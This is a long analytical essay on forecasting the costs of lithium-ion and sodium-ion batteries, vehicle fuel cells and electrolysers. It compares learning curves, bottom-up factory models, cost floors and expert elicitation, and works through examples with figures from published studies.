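At a 20% learning rate, changing the demand forecast from no growth to net zero lowers the price by $21. With three doublings, raising the learning rate from 14% to 30% lowers it by $30. An analyst with limited time should probably spend more of it on the learning rate than on the demand forecast.

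Doublings also take longer as an industry matures. Each one requires as much production as all previous years combined, so doublings keep the same pace only if yearly output keeps growing at the same rate. Once output levels off, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. By the estimates above, the latest doubling took a little over two years. The next should take nearly three years, the one after it about three and a half, and the third between four and a half and six, finishing between 2037 and 2039.

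Growth in electric car sales has to slow, because they can't exceed the whole market. BloombergNEF (2026) expects electric cars to make up 27% of car sales in 2026 and 52% in 2035. It slightly lowered its long-term outlook this year because the United States had rolled back regulations and the Chinese market was maturing.

### Wright's law and Moore's law

The general form of Moore's law assumes that cost falls by a constant percentage each year, whatever happens to production. When cumulative production grows exponentially, it gives the same result as Wright's law. If production grows by a fraction g each year, then after t years it is X₀(1 + g)ᵗ, where X₀ is production at the start. Putting this into Wright's law gives

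Y = aX₀ᵇ(1 + g)ᵇᵗ

Only (1 + g)ᵇᵗ changes with time, so cost falls by the same fraction, 1 − (1 + g)ᵇ, every year.

In Ziegler and Trancik's results, prices fell 13% a year both for cylindrical cells and for all cells together, but the learning rate was 24% for cylindrical cells and 20% overall. The learning rates differ because production of cylindrical cells grew more slowly, so the same price fall came over fewer doublings. These figures imply that production doubled about every 1.9 years for cylindrical cells and about every 1.6 years for all cells.

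It also means that past battery prices can't easily show which law is right, since both fit them well. But the two laws give very different prices for 2040. A 13% fall every year for 14 years would take a $104 pack to about $15, while Wright's law at 20% gives about $50. The yearly rule assumes that prices will keep falling as fast as they did when production was doubling every year or two.

Wright's law seems the safer choice, partly because $15 is roughly what the cathode material alone costs in an LFP cell today. A projection that uses a yearly rate should at least reduce it as growth slows. For instance, with a learning rate of 20% and cumulative production growing by 10% a year, prices fall by only 3% a year.

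### What made batteries cheaper

A learning curve shows that battery prices fell as production grew, but this doesn't prove that the growth in production caused the fall. Cheaper batteries also sell better, and bne IntelliNews describes a loop in which each effect reinforces the other. A regression can't separate the effect of production on price from the effect of price on sales. Suppose laboratory research alone had cut prices by 13% a year, and every 1% cut had raised sales by about 3%. The plot of price against production would look much the same, with the same 20% learning rate, even though production had no effect on cost.

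Whether sales or research drives down battery prices matters most to a government deciding which to subsidise. It also matters to a forecaster, because if research is the main cause, prices needn't fall more slowly when sales growth slows.

Prices can also move for reasons unrelated to either. In 2026 cumulative production grew by about a third, which at a 20% learning rate should have lowered the price by 9%. Kothari reports that storage demand and trade disruption instead pushed the average pack price up by 5%. Cheaper raw materials can also lower prices. Tian Qingjun, a senior vice-president at the Chinese energy company Envision, told 陆 that lithium carbonate had fallen from a peak of about 210,000 yuan a tonne to about 80,000. Tian estimated that this alone could cut the cost of a storage system by more than 15%, nearly as much as a doubling of cumulative production would. Envision sells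 storage systems, so the estimate may be optimistic.

The best evidence on why battery costs fell comes from breaking down the cost of a cell. *Determinants of lithium-ion battery technology cost decline* (Ziegler, Song and Trancik, 2021) gives an equation for the cost of a cylindrical cell based on its materials, their prices, the energy the cell stores and the size of the factory. The estimated cost fell from about $810 per kWh in the late 1990s to about $210 in the early 2010s, in 2018 dollars.

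Many of these changed at once, so the researchers needed a rule for dividing the fall in cost among them. Suppose the cost of one part of a cell falls from $200 to $50 per kWh because the part's price halves and the cell stores twice as much energy. If the researchers changed one variable at a time, they would attribute $100 of the fall to whichever they changed first and $50 to the other. They instead use logarithms, so that equal proportional changes count equally, and attribute $75 to each.

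| Change | Share of the fall in cost |
|---|---|
| More charge stored in each cell | 38% |
| Cheaper cathode materials | 18% |
| Cheaper anodes, electrolyte, separators and other parts | 21% |
| Larger factories and lower non-material costs | 14% |
| Use of more of the cathode's capacity | 9.5% |
| Less waste in manufacturing | 2% |
| Larger area of metal foil | −2.5% |

The standard cell held 1.7 amp-hours in the first period and 3.1 in the second, which spread the cost of the can, the foils and the factory over nearly twice as much charge. Factories grew from about 27 million to 120 million cells a year. The 14% for factories and other non-material costs is the least certain figure, with a range of 1% to 26%.

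Ziegler and colleagues then assigned each change to a broader cause. Research and development accounted for about 54% of the fall, economies of scale for nearly 30%, learning-by-doing for only 2%, and other causes, such as metal prices, for the remaining 14%. Some of these assignments are judgement calls, such as splitting the fall in cathode prices equally between research, scale and other causes. Research still had the largest share under nearly every alternative they tried.

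These results still leave a good case that production growth lowers costs, as Wright's law predicts, though a weaker one than the neat line on the chart suggests. Learning on the production line seems to have had almost no effect, but the study defined learning-by-doing narrowly, as improvements from routine commercial production, which in practice meant less waste. It counted pilot production lines as research. Companies also pay for research partly because they expect to sell more batteries, so higher sales can lower costs through the research budget. Economies of scale also link production growth to lower costs.

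The study also stops in 2015, at the end of its second period. By the production estimate above, factories have made about 96% of all lithium-ion capacity since then. The study covers cylindrical cells with high energy density and leaves out LFP, which now makes up most of the market for vehicle batteries. Scale may have mattered more since 2015. Ziegler and colleagues note that economies of scale later became the main cause of falling solar panel costs, and they leave open whether the same will happen with batteries.

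### Two-factor curves

Some analysts try to separate research from production by adding a second variable to the curve:

Y = aXᵇZᶜ

Here Z is a measure of research, such as the cumulative number of patents or cumulative research spending, and c is another negative exponent. The analyst estimates b and c together from the same kind of regression. Cost then falls by a fraction 1 − 2ᵇ when production doubles and research stays the same, and by 1 − 2ᶜ when research doubles and production stays the same.

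Ziegler and Trancik found that battery prices fell by 40% with each doubling of cumulative patent filings, and that patents fitted the price data better than production did. But patents and production both rose throughout the period, so the data contain little information about what happens when only one rises. Ziegler and colleagues warn that two-factor curves can overfit limited data and reveal little about how costs fell.

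Given the rates above, one could explain past prices by a 20% fall per doubling of production and no effect from patents, or by a 40% fall per doubling of patents and no effect from production. Attributing half the decline to each, at about 11% per doubling of production and 23% per doubling of patents, would fit roughly as well. A projection using this last pair of rates also needs a forecast of patents. After three doublings of production, a $104 pack would cost $74 if patenting stopped, $57 if cumulative patents doubled once and $44 if they doubled twice.

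## Checking the curve with materials, factory models and expert judgement

A learning curve does not account for what goes into a battery, so it can project a price below the cost of the metals inside. Other methods start from materials and factories, or from what specialists expect. In *Battery cost forecasting*, Mauler, Duffner and colleagues (2021) searched more than 2,000 publications and found 53 with original forecasts for lithium-based batteries. They grouped the forecasts by method into four types: learning curves, averages of earlier forecasts, expert elicitation (structured interviews in which specialists estimate future costs) and bottom-up models, which add up the costs of a specified battery made in a specified factory.

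Of the 360 estimates in the 53 studies, 237 are for specific years and 123 are for a technology, with no date. A curve through the dated estimates falls to $132 per kWh in 2030, $92 in 2040 and $71 in 2050. Mauler and colleagues warn against treating this curve as a forecast. It combines predictions made over a decade, including some from when packs cost over $1,000 per kWh, and its value for 2020 is about $230, compared with a market price of $137 that year. The 2026 average of $104 for battery-electric vehicle packs is already well below the curve's value for 2030.

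Studies that average earlier forecasts have the same weakness. One of the five that Mauler and colleagues compared left out the three lowest of its 20 sources, and its forecast was among the most pessimistic compared with actual prices. The two that came closest used recent sources and kept the low estimates. But both included BloombergNEF's forecasts, and Mauler and colleagues judged them against BloombergNEF's prices, so the close match is partly circular.

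### How a bottom-up model works

The most widely used bottom-up model is BatPaC (Battery Performance and Cost). Argonne National Laboratory's *Technoeconomic Analysis of Chemical and Electrochemical Technologies* describes it as a spreadsheet with default values that users can override. The user chooses a chemistry and sets the energy, power and layout of the pack. BatPaC then designs flat pouch cells to meet those targets and arranges them in modules inside the pack.

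The next step is to work out how much material the cells need. For the cathode, a rough formula is:

kg per kWh = 1,000 / (capacity in mAh per gram × voltage)

In the studies that Mauler and colleagues reviewed, LFP was cheaper by weight than NMC811, a nickel-rich version of NMC, but slightly more expensive per kilowatt-hour because it stores less energy per kilogram. LFP stores 158 mAh per gram on average at about 3.4 volts, so a kilowatt-hour needs 1.9 kg. NMC811 stores 200 mAh per gram at about 3.75 volts, so a kilowatt-hour needs 1.3 kg. At the average prices assumed in the studies, $17.50 per kg for LFP and $22.70 for NMC811, the cathode costs $33 per kWh with LFP and $30 with NMC811.

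The market turned out differently, probably in large part because of the assumed price of LFP. Cathode material now costs roughly $15 per kWh in an LFP cell, which implies about $8 per kg. None of the studies that stated an LFP price assumed less than $12 per kg, and one wrong material price can put a bottom-up model far off even when it gets the chemistry right.

Electrode thickness also affects cost. Each layer of cathode needs metal foil and a separator, so increasing the coating from 70 to 100 micrometres cuts the area of both per kilowatt-hour by 30%, but a thicker electrode delivers less power. BatPaC includes such physical limits, and Argonne National Laboratory's *Modeling the Performance and Cost of Lithium-Ion Batteries for Electric-Drive Vehicles* cites this as an advantage over models that extrapolate linearly, which can make an unworkable design look cheap.

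BatPaC then prices the factory one step at a time. Battery Technology's *Techno-Economics and Battery Business Reality* lists some of the steps, including slitting the electrodes, stacking the cells, welding, X-ray inspection and assembling the pack. Each step has a cost for equipment, labour and floor space in a baseline plant that makes 50 GWh a year, and the model rescales these costs for plants of other sizes. Larger equipment usually costs less per unit of output. If doubling the output of a coating line raises its cost by 60%, its cost per kilowatt-hour falls by 20%.

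Yield is the share of cells that pass inspection. At a 95% yield, the factory buys materials for 100 cells and sells 95, so a materials cost of $60 per kWh rises to $63 per kWh sold. At a 99% yield, it rises to $61.

Overheads and depreciation come last, and some models leave them out. A factory can cost $60–100 per kilowatt-hour of yearly capacity (Pechancová, Hrbáčková and colleagues, 2026, *From minerals to dollars*). Spread over ten years, a cost of $80 adds $8 to each kilowatt-hour produced if the factory runs at full capacity, and $16 if it runs at half.

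These choices can matter more than the chemistry. Mauler and colleagues found pack estimates for NMC811 that differed by almost a factor of four, although both assumed the same cathode capacity:

| Assumption | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Pack cost per kWh | $84 | $318 |
| Electrode thickness | 100 micrometres | 70 micrometres |
| Plant output per year | 35 GWh | 2 GWh |
| Yield | 99% | 95% |
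| Labour per hour | $10 | $18 |
| Building cost per square metre | $1,292 | $3,000 |

By the calculation above, the difference in yield explains only a few dollars of the gap. The small plant and thin electrodes probably explain much more. Anyone comparing two bottom-up estimates should check plant size before chemistry.

### Turning a factory model into a forecast

A bottom-up model gives the cost of a particular battery from a particular factory, so to forecast costs, an analyst has to decide which improvements will happen and when. In *Sodium-ion battery cost projections and their impact on the global energy system*, Keiner, Jasper and colleagues (2026) ran a modified BatPaC with the material performance expected in 2023, 2027, 2030 and 2035. They kept the factory at 30 GWh a year and held material prices at a five-year average, so the results show only the savings from better materials,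 not those from larger factories or less scrap. They used these results to calibrate learning curves rather than as forecasts.

It is sensible to check the curve against a factory model, which can show whether any known design would reach the projected price. Mauler and colleagues found no such design for about half of the forecasts for specific years after 2030, because those forecasts were below $84, the lowest bottom-up estimate. This turned out to be weak evidence against low prices. The average LFP pack cost $81 in 2025, although the lowest bottom-up estimate for LFP had been $107. Mauler and colleagues had noted at the time that none of the models included the savings from building cells directly into the pack.

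Agreement among bottom-up studies is also weaker evidence than it seems, because many of them rely on BatPaC. Pechancová and colleagues compared sixteen cost models published between 2007 and 2024, and half of them use BatPaC or take prices from its database. Keiner and colleagues found the same dependence in studies of sodium-ion batteries. If BatPaC's price for a material is wrong, many of these studies will contain the same error.

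### Simulating metal prices

None of the sixteen models included a formal uncertainty analysis, and most used a single fixed price for each material. To show the uncertainty this leaves out, Pechancová and colleagues simulated the cost of three NMC cathodes, but not LFP. NMC-111 contains equal parts of nickel, manganese and cobalt, NMC-811 is 80% nickel, and NMC-9525 is 95% nickel. In each of 1,000 runs, they drew metal prices at random from daily records before 2021 and used them to calculate cathode costs for the two years from January 2023.

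| Cathode | Median cost, NMC-111 = 100 | Width of the 5–95% range, as a share of the median | Actual values inside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMC-111 | 100 | 18% | 29% |
| NMC-811 | 88 | 22% | 25% |
| NMC-9525 | 85 | 24% | 22% |

The first two columns of figures are for January 2023, and the last comes from a test on prices before 2021. Pechancová and colleagues conclude that NMC-111 has the widest range because it contains the most cobalt, but their table of results gives it the narrowest. Replacing cobalt with nickel may only swap one metal with a volatile price for another.

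The last column shows a bigger problem. A 5–95% range should contain 90% of actual values, but these contained less than 30%. Pechancová and colleagues say that most misses came from shocks that no price history could predict, and that wider ranges would be less useful for decisions. This isn't very convincing, because battery buyers want to know about the risk of price shocks. The simulation also excluded 2021 and 2022, when metal prices spiked, and it can't produce a price outside the range of its records. According to the same review, changes in nickel, cobalt and lithium prices can move the cost of a pack by $10–30 per kWh, which is a more useful figure for a 2040 projection.

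### Adding a cost floor

A cost floor stops a learning curve from falling below the cost of materials. The analyst subtracts the floor from today's price, applies the learning rate to what remains and adds the floor back:

Y = (Y₀ − F)(X/X₀)ᵇ + F

Here Y₀ is today's price, F is the floor, and X/X₀ is the growth in cumulative production. At a 20% learning rate, three doublings of cumulative production would cut the price of the $104 pack to $53 if there were no floor. With a floor of $30, the learning rate applies only to the other $74, which falls to $38, so the pack costs $68.

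This common calculation contains a mistake. The 20% rate describes how fast the whole price fell, so if $30 of the price never fell, the rest must have fallen faster. Subtracting $30 from the 2018 and 2025 pack prices that gave the 20% rate raises it to 24%, and the pack then costs $62 after three doublings, not $68.

| Floor, $ per kWh | Pack price with the 20% rate | Learning rate refitted above the floor | Pack price with the refitted rate |
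|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $53 | 20% | $53 |
| 15 | $61 | 22% | $57 |
| 30 | $68 | 24% | $62 |
| 45 | $75 | 27% | $68 |

Every refitted curve matches the same two past prices, so the analyst has to choose the floor on other grounds. A floor that counts only the minerals is lower and easier to defend than one that counts everything the cell maker buys. Pechancová and colleagues put raw materials at 50–70% of battery cost, which would make the broader floor $29–41 for a $58 LFP cell. But part of that sum pays suppliers to turn minerals into battery-grade materials, and suppliers can get better at this.

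### The argument that materials limit learning

Hsieh, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning only buys you so much*, made the best-known case for a floor on battery prices. They argued that ordinary learning curves were leading people to expect batteries to cost less than the materials in them. In their two-stage model of NMC packs, the cost of the active materials falls towards the cost of the minerals they contain at a learning rate of 3.5%, and the price of the pack falls towards the cost of the active materials at a learning rate of 16.5%.

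Active materials made up only 12% of the pack price in 2015, so the floor hardly mattered at first. By 2030 they would make up about half. The model gave a pack price of $124 per kWh in 2030, in 2017 dollars, with a range of $93 to $140 depending on metal prices. An ordinary learning curve with the same data gave $77. Hsieh and colleagues concluded that NMC packs were unlikely to reach $100 per kWh, and that electric cars would need strong government support to dominate the market even after 2030.

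Prices fell much faster than this. The model projected a price of $143 in 2017 dollars for 2025, or roughly $185 after adjusting for inflation, but the average NMC pack that year cost $128. The $143 was only the model's figure for that year, although Energy Explained's *Batteries and Learning Curves* presents it as a limit below which prices could never fall. The ordinary curve did better. Its $77 for 2030 is roughly $100 in 2026 dollars, close to what the average electric-vehicle pack costs now, although that average is low partly because of the spread of LFP.

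The logic of the floor was sound, but two of its assumptions were wrong. One was that cobalt would keep getting more expensive. Its price had risen from about $25 per kg in early 2016 to more than $90 in March 2018. Hsieh and colleagues tried to exclude the part of this rise caused by politics, but their main case still added $13.30 per kg every year, which would have made cobalt about $120 per kg more expensive by 2025 than in 2016. After the 2024 price survey, Energy Explained found that cobalt was cheaper than in 2019 after inflation and lithium was at about its 2019 price. The $93 came from the case in which metals stayed at their 2016 prices, which Hsieh and colleagues had called "quite unlikely".

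Hsieh and colleagues also expected Chinese manufacturers to move from LFP to NMC, as some were doing at the time. Instead, LFP made up more than half of the world's electric-vehicle batteries by 2025. Their model could switch each year to the cheapest version of NMC, but not to a battery without nickel or cobalt. They did recommend developing chemistries that used less of the expensive metals, which is roughly what carmakers did.

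A cost floor therefore applies to only one chemistry, and a high floor gives manufacturers a reason to switch to another. According to Altiorem's *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, a summary of research by Way and colleagues, actual costs have repeatedly fallen below the floors built into widely used energy models. An analyst who uses a floor should be able to state which materials it includes, how much of each and at what price.

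### A separate curve for each material

Yao, Benson and Chueh (2024), in *How quickly can sodium-ion learn?*, built a floor in this way. They fitted a learning curve to each material in a cell and added the results:

cell price = sum of M × [(a₀ − f₀)(X/X₀)ᵇ + f] + manufacturing cost

For each material, a₀ is today's price per kilogram, f₀ is the cost of the minerals in it today, f is their cost in the future year, and M is the kilograms needed per kilowatt-hour. M also falls over time, towards a limit set by chemistry and engineering. Manufacturing has its own learning curve, which has no floor.

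Suppose a cathode material costs $8 per kg, including $3 of minerals, and a cell needs 2 kg per kWh. The cathode then costs $16 per kWh. After three doublings of cumulative production at a 10% learning rate, the mineral cost stays at $3 but the other $5 falls to $3.65, so the material costs $6.65 per kg and the cathode $13.30 per kWh. If better cells also need only 1.8 kg per kWh, the cathode costs about $12 per kWh.

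When Yao and colleagues fitted these curves to past prices, every material had a learning rate below the average of about 21% for whole cells. They attribute the difference to cells needing less material per kilowatt-hour over time, which fits the earlier finding that storing more charge in each cell was the largest single source of savings. This explanation is also a reason to doubt that the historical rate will last until 2040. Graphite anodes, for example, already store nearly as much charge as theoretically possible.

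For LFP cells, Yao and colleagues projected $51 per kWh in 2030 if lithium carbonate cost just under $22,000 a tonne, and $45 if it cost about $10,500, all in 2023 dollars. The higher projection is about $55 in 2026 dollars, only slightly below the $58 that LFP cells cost in 2026. An ordinary curve at the historical rate would bring the cost of cells almost down to the cost of their minerals by 2050, which Yao and colleagues consider too optimistic.

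The two LFP projections also show how much lithium prices affect cell costs. A difference of $11,500 a tonne changes the cell's cost by $6 per kWh, which implies about half a kilogram of lithium carbonate per kWh. The fall from about 210,000 to 80,000 yuan a tonne that Envision's Tian described in December 2026 is about $18,500 a tonne at 7 yuan to the dollar. That should lower the cost of an LFP cell by nearly $10 per kWh, or about a sixth of its price. Even without any learning, the cells for a 75 kWh car would cost about $700 less before any mark-up.

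Buyers may not receive all of this saving. Tian told 陆 that equipment makers would keep part of it as profit. China is also phasing out a tax rebate on exported batteries. It cut the rebate from 9% to 6% in April 2026 and will end it in January 2027. Losing the last 6% adds about $5 to the price of an $88 pack, half of what cheaper lithium saves. BloombergNEF still expects the average pack price to fall in 2027.

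Because metal prices swing this much, the price on the day an analyst builds a model is a poor guide to the price in 2040. Keiner and colleagues used average prices from 2019 to 2024 because they considered forecasts of metal prices extremely uncertain. An average is a reasonable central value if the analyst also tests a high and a low price.

### What a new chemistry does to the floor

Sodium-ion batteries work much like lithium-ion ones but contain no lithium. They use hard carbon instead of graphite and aluminium foil instead of copper. Factories can make them on existing lithium-ion lines with minor changes. They will not necessarily become cheaper, though, because they store less energy per kilogram, so each kilowatt-hour needs more material.

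Yao and colleagues modelled several versions of the sodium cell and found that the cheapest ingredients did not always make the cheapest cell. Sodium iron phosphate cathodes contain few costly minerals and cost less than half as much as nickel-based ones, but they store so little energy that the cell has difficulty competing on price. A tin anode initially makes a nickel-based sodium cell about 30% cheaper than a hard carbon anode does, but the price then falls more slowly because the tin anode is already close to its mineral cost and engineers have little room to improve it. Removing nickel from the cathode lowers the minimum price set by mineral costs.

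Yao and colleagues ran 6,048 scenarios with different designs, metal prices and market growth. In 2,522 of them, sodium-ion never reached an 80% chance of being cheaper than LFP before 2050. If the price of lithium rose by 2027 and stayed around $50,000 a tonne, more than 55% of the sodium-ion designs reached that 80% chance before 2035. At around $10,000, virtually none did unless something also disrupted the supply of graphite or another lithium-ion material. Lithium now sells for 80,000 yuan (about $11,400) a tonne, close to the lower price. The results probably overstate sodium-ion's chances, because they assume that factories could switch to it immediately with high yields and that lithium-ion chemistry would not advance to its next generation.

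Even if sodium-ion never becomes the cheapest battery, it could limit how expensive LFP gets. Keiner and colleagues argue that any disruption to lithium supply would cause a shift to sodium, and they consider worries about shortages resolved. They may be right about stationary storage, where weight matters little. The argument is weaker for cars and trucks, because a heavier battery reduces range or payload. A projection for a cheap city car could reasonably cap the battery price during a lithium shortage at the price of a sodium pack, but a projection for a long-haul truck probably shouldn't.

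### When to ask experts

Expert elicitation has a poor record for lithium-ion batteries. Mauler and colleagues found four such studies, with between 7 and 14 experts each. In one, estimates for 2030 ranged from $200 to $750 per kWh, and in another from $20 to $511. In a third, most experts' estimates for the whole pack did not match the sum of their estimates for its parts. More than half of them were also uncomfortable answering questions about manufacturing. Most of the savings they named involved materials and design, so they may have underestimated the savings from better factories.

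In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared expert forecasts for energy technologies with forecasts from statistical models based on Wright's law and Moore's law. The models' ranges contained the actual 2019 costs more often, and their central estimates were closer. Both methods underestimated progress for almost every technology. For 2030, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models, although their past accuracy did little to justify the extra confidence.

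But a learning curve needs past prices, which a new technology doesn't have. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* points out that experts are often the only source of cost estimates in such cases. Solid-state batteries, which replace the liquid electrolyte with a solid one, are an example. A factory model can't determine their cost because nobody knows what the materials will cost at scale. The studies in Mauler and colleagues' review assumed $10 to $100 per kg for the solid electrolyte and $100 to $1,000 for lithium foil.

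For such cases, it seems better to ask experts about the technology than about its future price. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a way to do this, which Sievert and colleagues published in 2024. Experts rate how complex each component is and how much each customer needs it customised, and the researchers then match these ratings to the learning rates of technologies with similar characteristics. In tests on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83–100%. An analyst could use the same method to choose a learning rate for solid-state batteries, but would still need a starting price.

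## Projecting the cost of fuel-cell systems and hydrogen tanks

Fuel-cell costs are harder to project than battery costs because companies have built so few fuel cells for vehicles. Analysts have no equivalent of BloombergNEF's yearly battery price survey to start from. Most published figures are engineering estimates of what a system would cost if it were made in a hypothetical factory. For example, Gibbons and Kleen (2026), in *Heavy-Duty Fuel Cell System Cost*, estimate that a truck system would cost $155 per kW from a factory making 50,000 a year. They estimate that existing manufacturing capacity, apparently in the United States alone, is under 1,000 systems a year, and that a system would cost $282 per kW at that volume.

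### One design at several yearly volumes

Both figures come from a bottom-up model that the consultancy Strategic Analysis runs for DOE. *2030 Fuel Cell Stack Manufacturing Capacities* (Ulsh, White and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which is much like that of the battery model BatPaC. Strategic Analysis prices each step of making one fixed design, then repeats the calculation for factories of different sizes.

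The truck design has to deliver 275 kW after 25,000 hours of driving, or about a million miles. The catalyst degrades over that time, so the stacks have 67% more active area than they would otherwise need. The results, in 2020 dollars per kW, are:

| Systems per year | Whole system | Stacks | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 282 | 184 | 98 |
| 5,000 | 203 | 123 | 80 |
| 10,000 | 188 | 113 | 75 |
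| 20,000 | 170 | 100 | 70 |
| 50,000 | 155 | 92 | 63 |
| 100,000 | 146 | 86 | 60 |

In 2026 dollars, these costs would be roughly a quarter higher. They exclude the battery, the hydrogen tank and the truck maker's own mark-up. But they include replacement filters, a pump and a humidifier over the life of the truck, so an analyst who adds maintenance separately may count those parts twice.

Most of the savings from higher production come at low volumes. Going from 1,000 to 5,000 systems a year saves $79 per kW, while going from 50,000 to 100,000 saves only $9. One reason is that platinum doesn't get cheaper as production increases. The stacks in each system contain about 184 grams of it, or nearly six troy ounces. At the model's fixed price of $1,500 an ounce, that comes to $32 per kW before any waste. Every $500 rise in the price per ounce would add about $11 per kW.

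Gibbons and Kleen give a 90% range of $139 to $175 for the cost at 50,000 systems a year. This range includes uncertainty about the design, such as how much power each square centimetre of the stack can deliver, but not about the factory. Ulsh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet demonstrated the assumed factory equipment at scale. The cost at today's production volume is far outside the range.

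### Cars and durability

A car's fuel cell doesn't have to last as long as a truck's, which makes it cheaper. In *Durability-Adjusted Fuel Cell System Cost*, Kleen and Padgett (2021) estimate a cost of $76 per kW, in 2016 dollars, for an 80 kW system that lasts 8,000 hours and is made in a factory that produces 100,000 a year. Without the cost of durability, the estimate would be $52 per kW. Of the extra $24, $10 pays for replacing parts such as pumps and hoses, $6 for a larger stack and gentler operation, $6 for unforeseen costs and $2 for monitoring equipment.

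Older cost estimates often left out durability. In 2006 a fuel-cell stack lasted about 2,000 hours, so a car would have needed four over its lifetime. Counting the extra stacks and parts raises that year's estimate from $165 to $481 per kW.

Even the $76 per kW estimate is for laboratory technology. *Early Market Transportation Fuel Cell Cost* (Padgett and Kleen, 2020) estimates that the fuel-cell system in a production car, the 2017 Toyota Mirai, cost $165 per kW at 3,000 systems a year, excluding Toyota's overheads and profit. A laboratory-based design would have cost $113 per kW at the same volume. Toyota used nearly three times as much platinum-group metal per square centimetre, and titanium plates instead of steel, so that the stack would last. At the Mirai's cost per kW, the 98 kW fuel-cell system in DOE's midsize car would cost about $16,200, compared with $7,400 at $76 per kW.

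### Separating scale from learning

Every row of the truck figures describes the same 2024 technology at a different yearly output, so the figures aren't a learning curve, although they look like one. In theory, a company with no experience would reach the lowest cost by opening a factory that makes 100,000 systems a year. The cost falls by an average of 9% with each doubling of yearly output, and the reduction shrinks from 13% at the smallest volumes to 6% at the largest.

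With production held constant at 50,000 systems a year, the estimated cost fell from $198 per kW in 2021 to $183, $173 and then $155 in 2024, or about 8% a year. Some of this drop came from revised assumptions. In the latest update, Strategic Analysis cut the platinum in the design by 22% after companies said less would be enough, and it lowered the allowance for replacement parts. But it also raised the prices of several materials by 30%.

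The Advanced Propulsion Centre is a British organisation that supports low-emission vehicle technology. Its *Reducing the cost of fuel cells* (2022) estimates that larger factories could cut the 2021 cost of fuel cells for cars by almost half, and that better technology could bring it down to a third by 2030.

One way to project a cost for 2040 is to choose a yearly volume, take the model's cost at that volume and apply a yearly rate of technical improvement. To reach $78 per kW in 2040, a factory making 50,000 truck systems a year would need the technology to improve by 4.2% a year from 2024. A factory making 1,000 a year would need 7.7%, which means keeping up the 2021–2024 pace for 16 years. Applying a learning rate as well would count much of the saving from larger factories twice, because learning rates fitted to past costs already include it.

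### Published learning rates

In *Technology learning for fuel cells*, Schoots, Kramer and van der Zwaan (2010) estimated a learning rate of 21%, with an error margin of four percentage points, for proton exchange membrane (PEM) fuel cells, the type used in vehicles. They had very little data. For the Canadian manufacturer Ballard, for instance, they had costs for 2002 to 2005 but no production figures, so they used worldwide fuel-cell capacity in cars and buses and assumed that Ballard's market share had stayed constant.

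Schoots and colleagues' results for other types of fuel cell show how unstable estimates of learning rates are. For the roughly 90 alkaline fuel cells used in NASA's Apollo programme, the learning rate was 9% before a redesign in 1967 and 27% afterwards. For a phosphoric acid system from the 1990s, the manufacturer published a rate of 25%, but Schoots and colleagues got 32% or 38% from the same data, depending on whether they included two forecasts.

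*Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) lists learning rates of 15% and 18% for PEM systems. It also lists 4% to 5% for molten carbonate fuel cells and −1% for solid oxide ones, which became slightly more expensive. Both types run at several hundred degrees, so they are a poor guide to vehicle costs. A rate of 15% to 20% therefore seems reasonable for a vehicle projection, with 25% as an optimistic case.

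These learning rates may not stay constant. Schoots and colleagues think that research, rather than production, explains a substantial part of the fall in costs, so cuts to research budgets could slow the decline. Wei, Smith and Sohn, who studied Japanese home fuel cells, point out that learning rates can change as a technology moves from low-volume to high-volume manufacturing, a shift that a projection to 2040 has to cover.

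### From $525 to $78 per kW

In the base case of Burke and colleagues, a truck fuel-cell system costs $525 per kW in 2020, $193 in 2025, $118 in 2030 and $78 in 2040. They based this on estimates for various production volumes and a judgement about future sales. Wright's law offers a separate check. The number of doublings the fall requires is

n = log(78/525) / log(1 − learning rate)

| Learning rate | Doublings needed | Rise in cumulative output |
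|---|---|---|
| 15% | 11.7 | 3,400-fold |
| 18% | 9.6 | 780-fold |
| 20% | 8.5 | 370-fold |
| 25% | 6.6 | 100-fold |

Lowering the learning rate from 20% to 15% multiplies the required production by nine. If the world had built 1,000 heavy-duty systems by 2020, it would need about 370,000 by 2040 at a 20% learning rate, but 3.4 million at 15%. Americans bought about 267,000 heavy-duty diesel trucks in 2023, so 370,000 systems is ambitious but possible, while 3.4 million equals nearly 13 years of those sales.

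Starting from DOE's current figure of $282 requires a smaller cost reduction but leaves less time to achieve it. Reaching $78 would take 5.8 doublings of cumulative output at a 20% learning rate, or 7.9 at 15%. Cumulative output would therefore have to grow by 33% or 48% a year, respectively, until 2040.

Burke and colleagues also give yearly volumes for their other two cases. In the low-cost case, output rises from 300 systems a year in 2020 to 300,000 in 2040, and the cost falls from $350 to $65 per kW. In the high-cost case, output rises to only 30,000 and the cost falls from $700 to $90. Assuming smooth growth and the same 1,000 systems at the start, the implied learning rates are about 15% in the low-cost case and 25% in the high-cost case. It is odd for the high-cost case to assume faster learning, which results from its cost starting twice as high but ending nearly as low. A more consistent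 high-cost case would end well above $90. One business-as-usual projection that Burke and colleagues collected falls only to $160 in 2040.

### Whose production counts

These calculations assume that truck fuel cells get cheaper only as companies make more of them. If car fuel cells count too, the starting total is larger, so each doubling takes more production. A 370-fold rise from the 30,000 systems of all kinds in 2020 would mean 11 million by 2040.

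In *The structure of technological learning*, Atouife and Jenkins (2026) examined this problem for electrolysers, which work roughly like fuel cells in reverse, using electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. Some electrolysers use a proton exchange membrane (PEM), as vehicle fuel cells do, and others use an older alkaline design. The world has about 24 GW of electrolysers, of which nearly all are alkaline and about 1 GW is PEM.

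At a 20% learning rate, cutting the cost of Western PEM stacks from about $600 to $100 per kW takes around eight doublings of cumulative capacity. If PEM and alkaline stacks share one learning curve, those doublings start from 24 GW and require 6,180 GW of new electrolysers. If PEM costs fall only with PEM production, 287 GW is enough. Spending on stacks would be more than $890 billion in the first case and $41 billion in the second.

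Modelling PEM and alkaline learning separately assumes that PEM makers gain nothing from alkaline sales. If Chinese and Western manufacturers also learn separately, each region's costs fall only as its own cumulative production doubles. Separate learning may still give a lower projected cost, but that figure depends on applying an ordinary learning rate to very small initial cumulative production, where the rate is least reliable. Atouife and Jenkins recommend running several versions, since more than one can be defensible.

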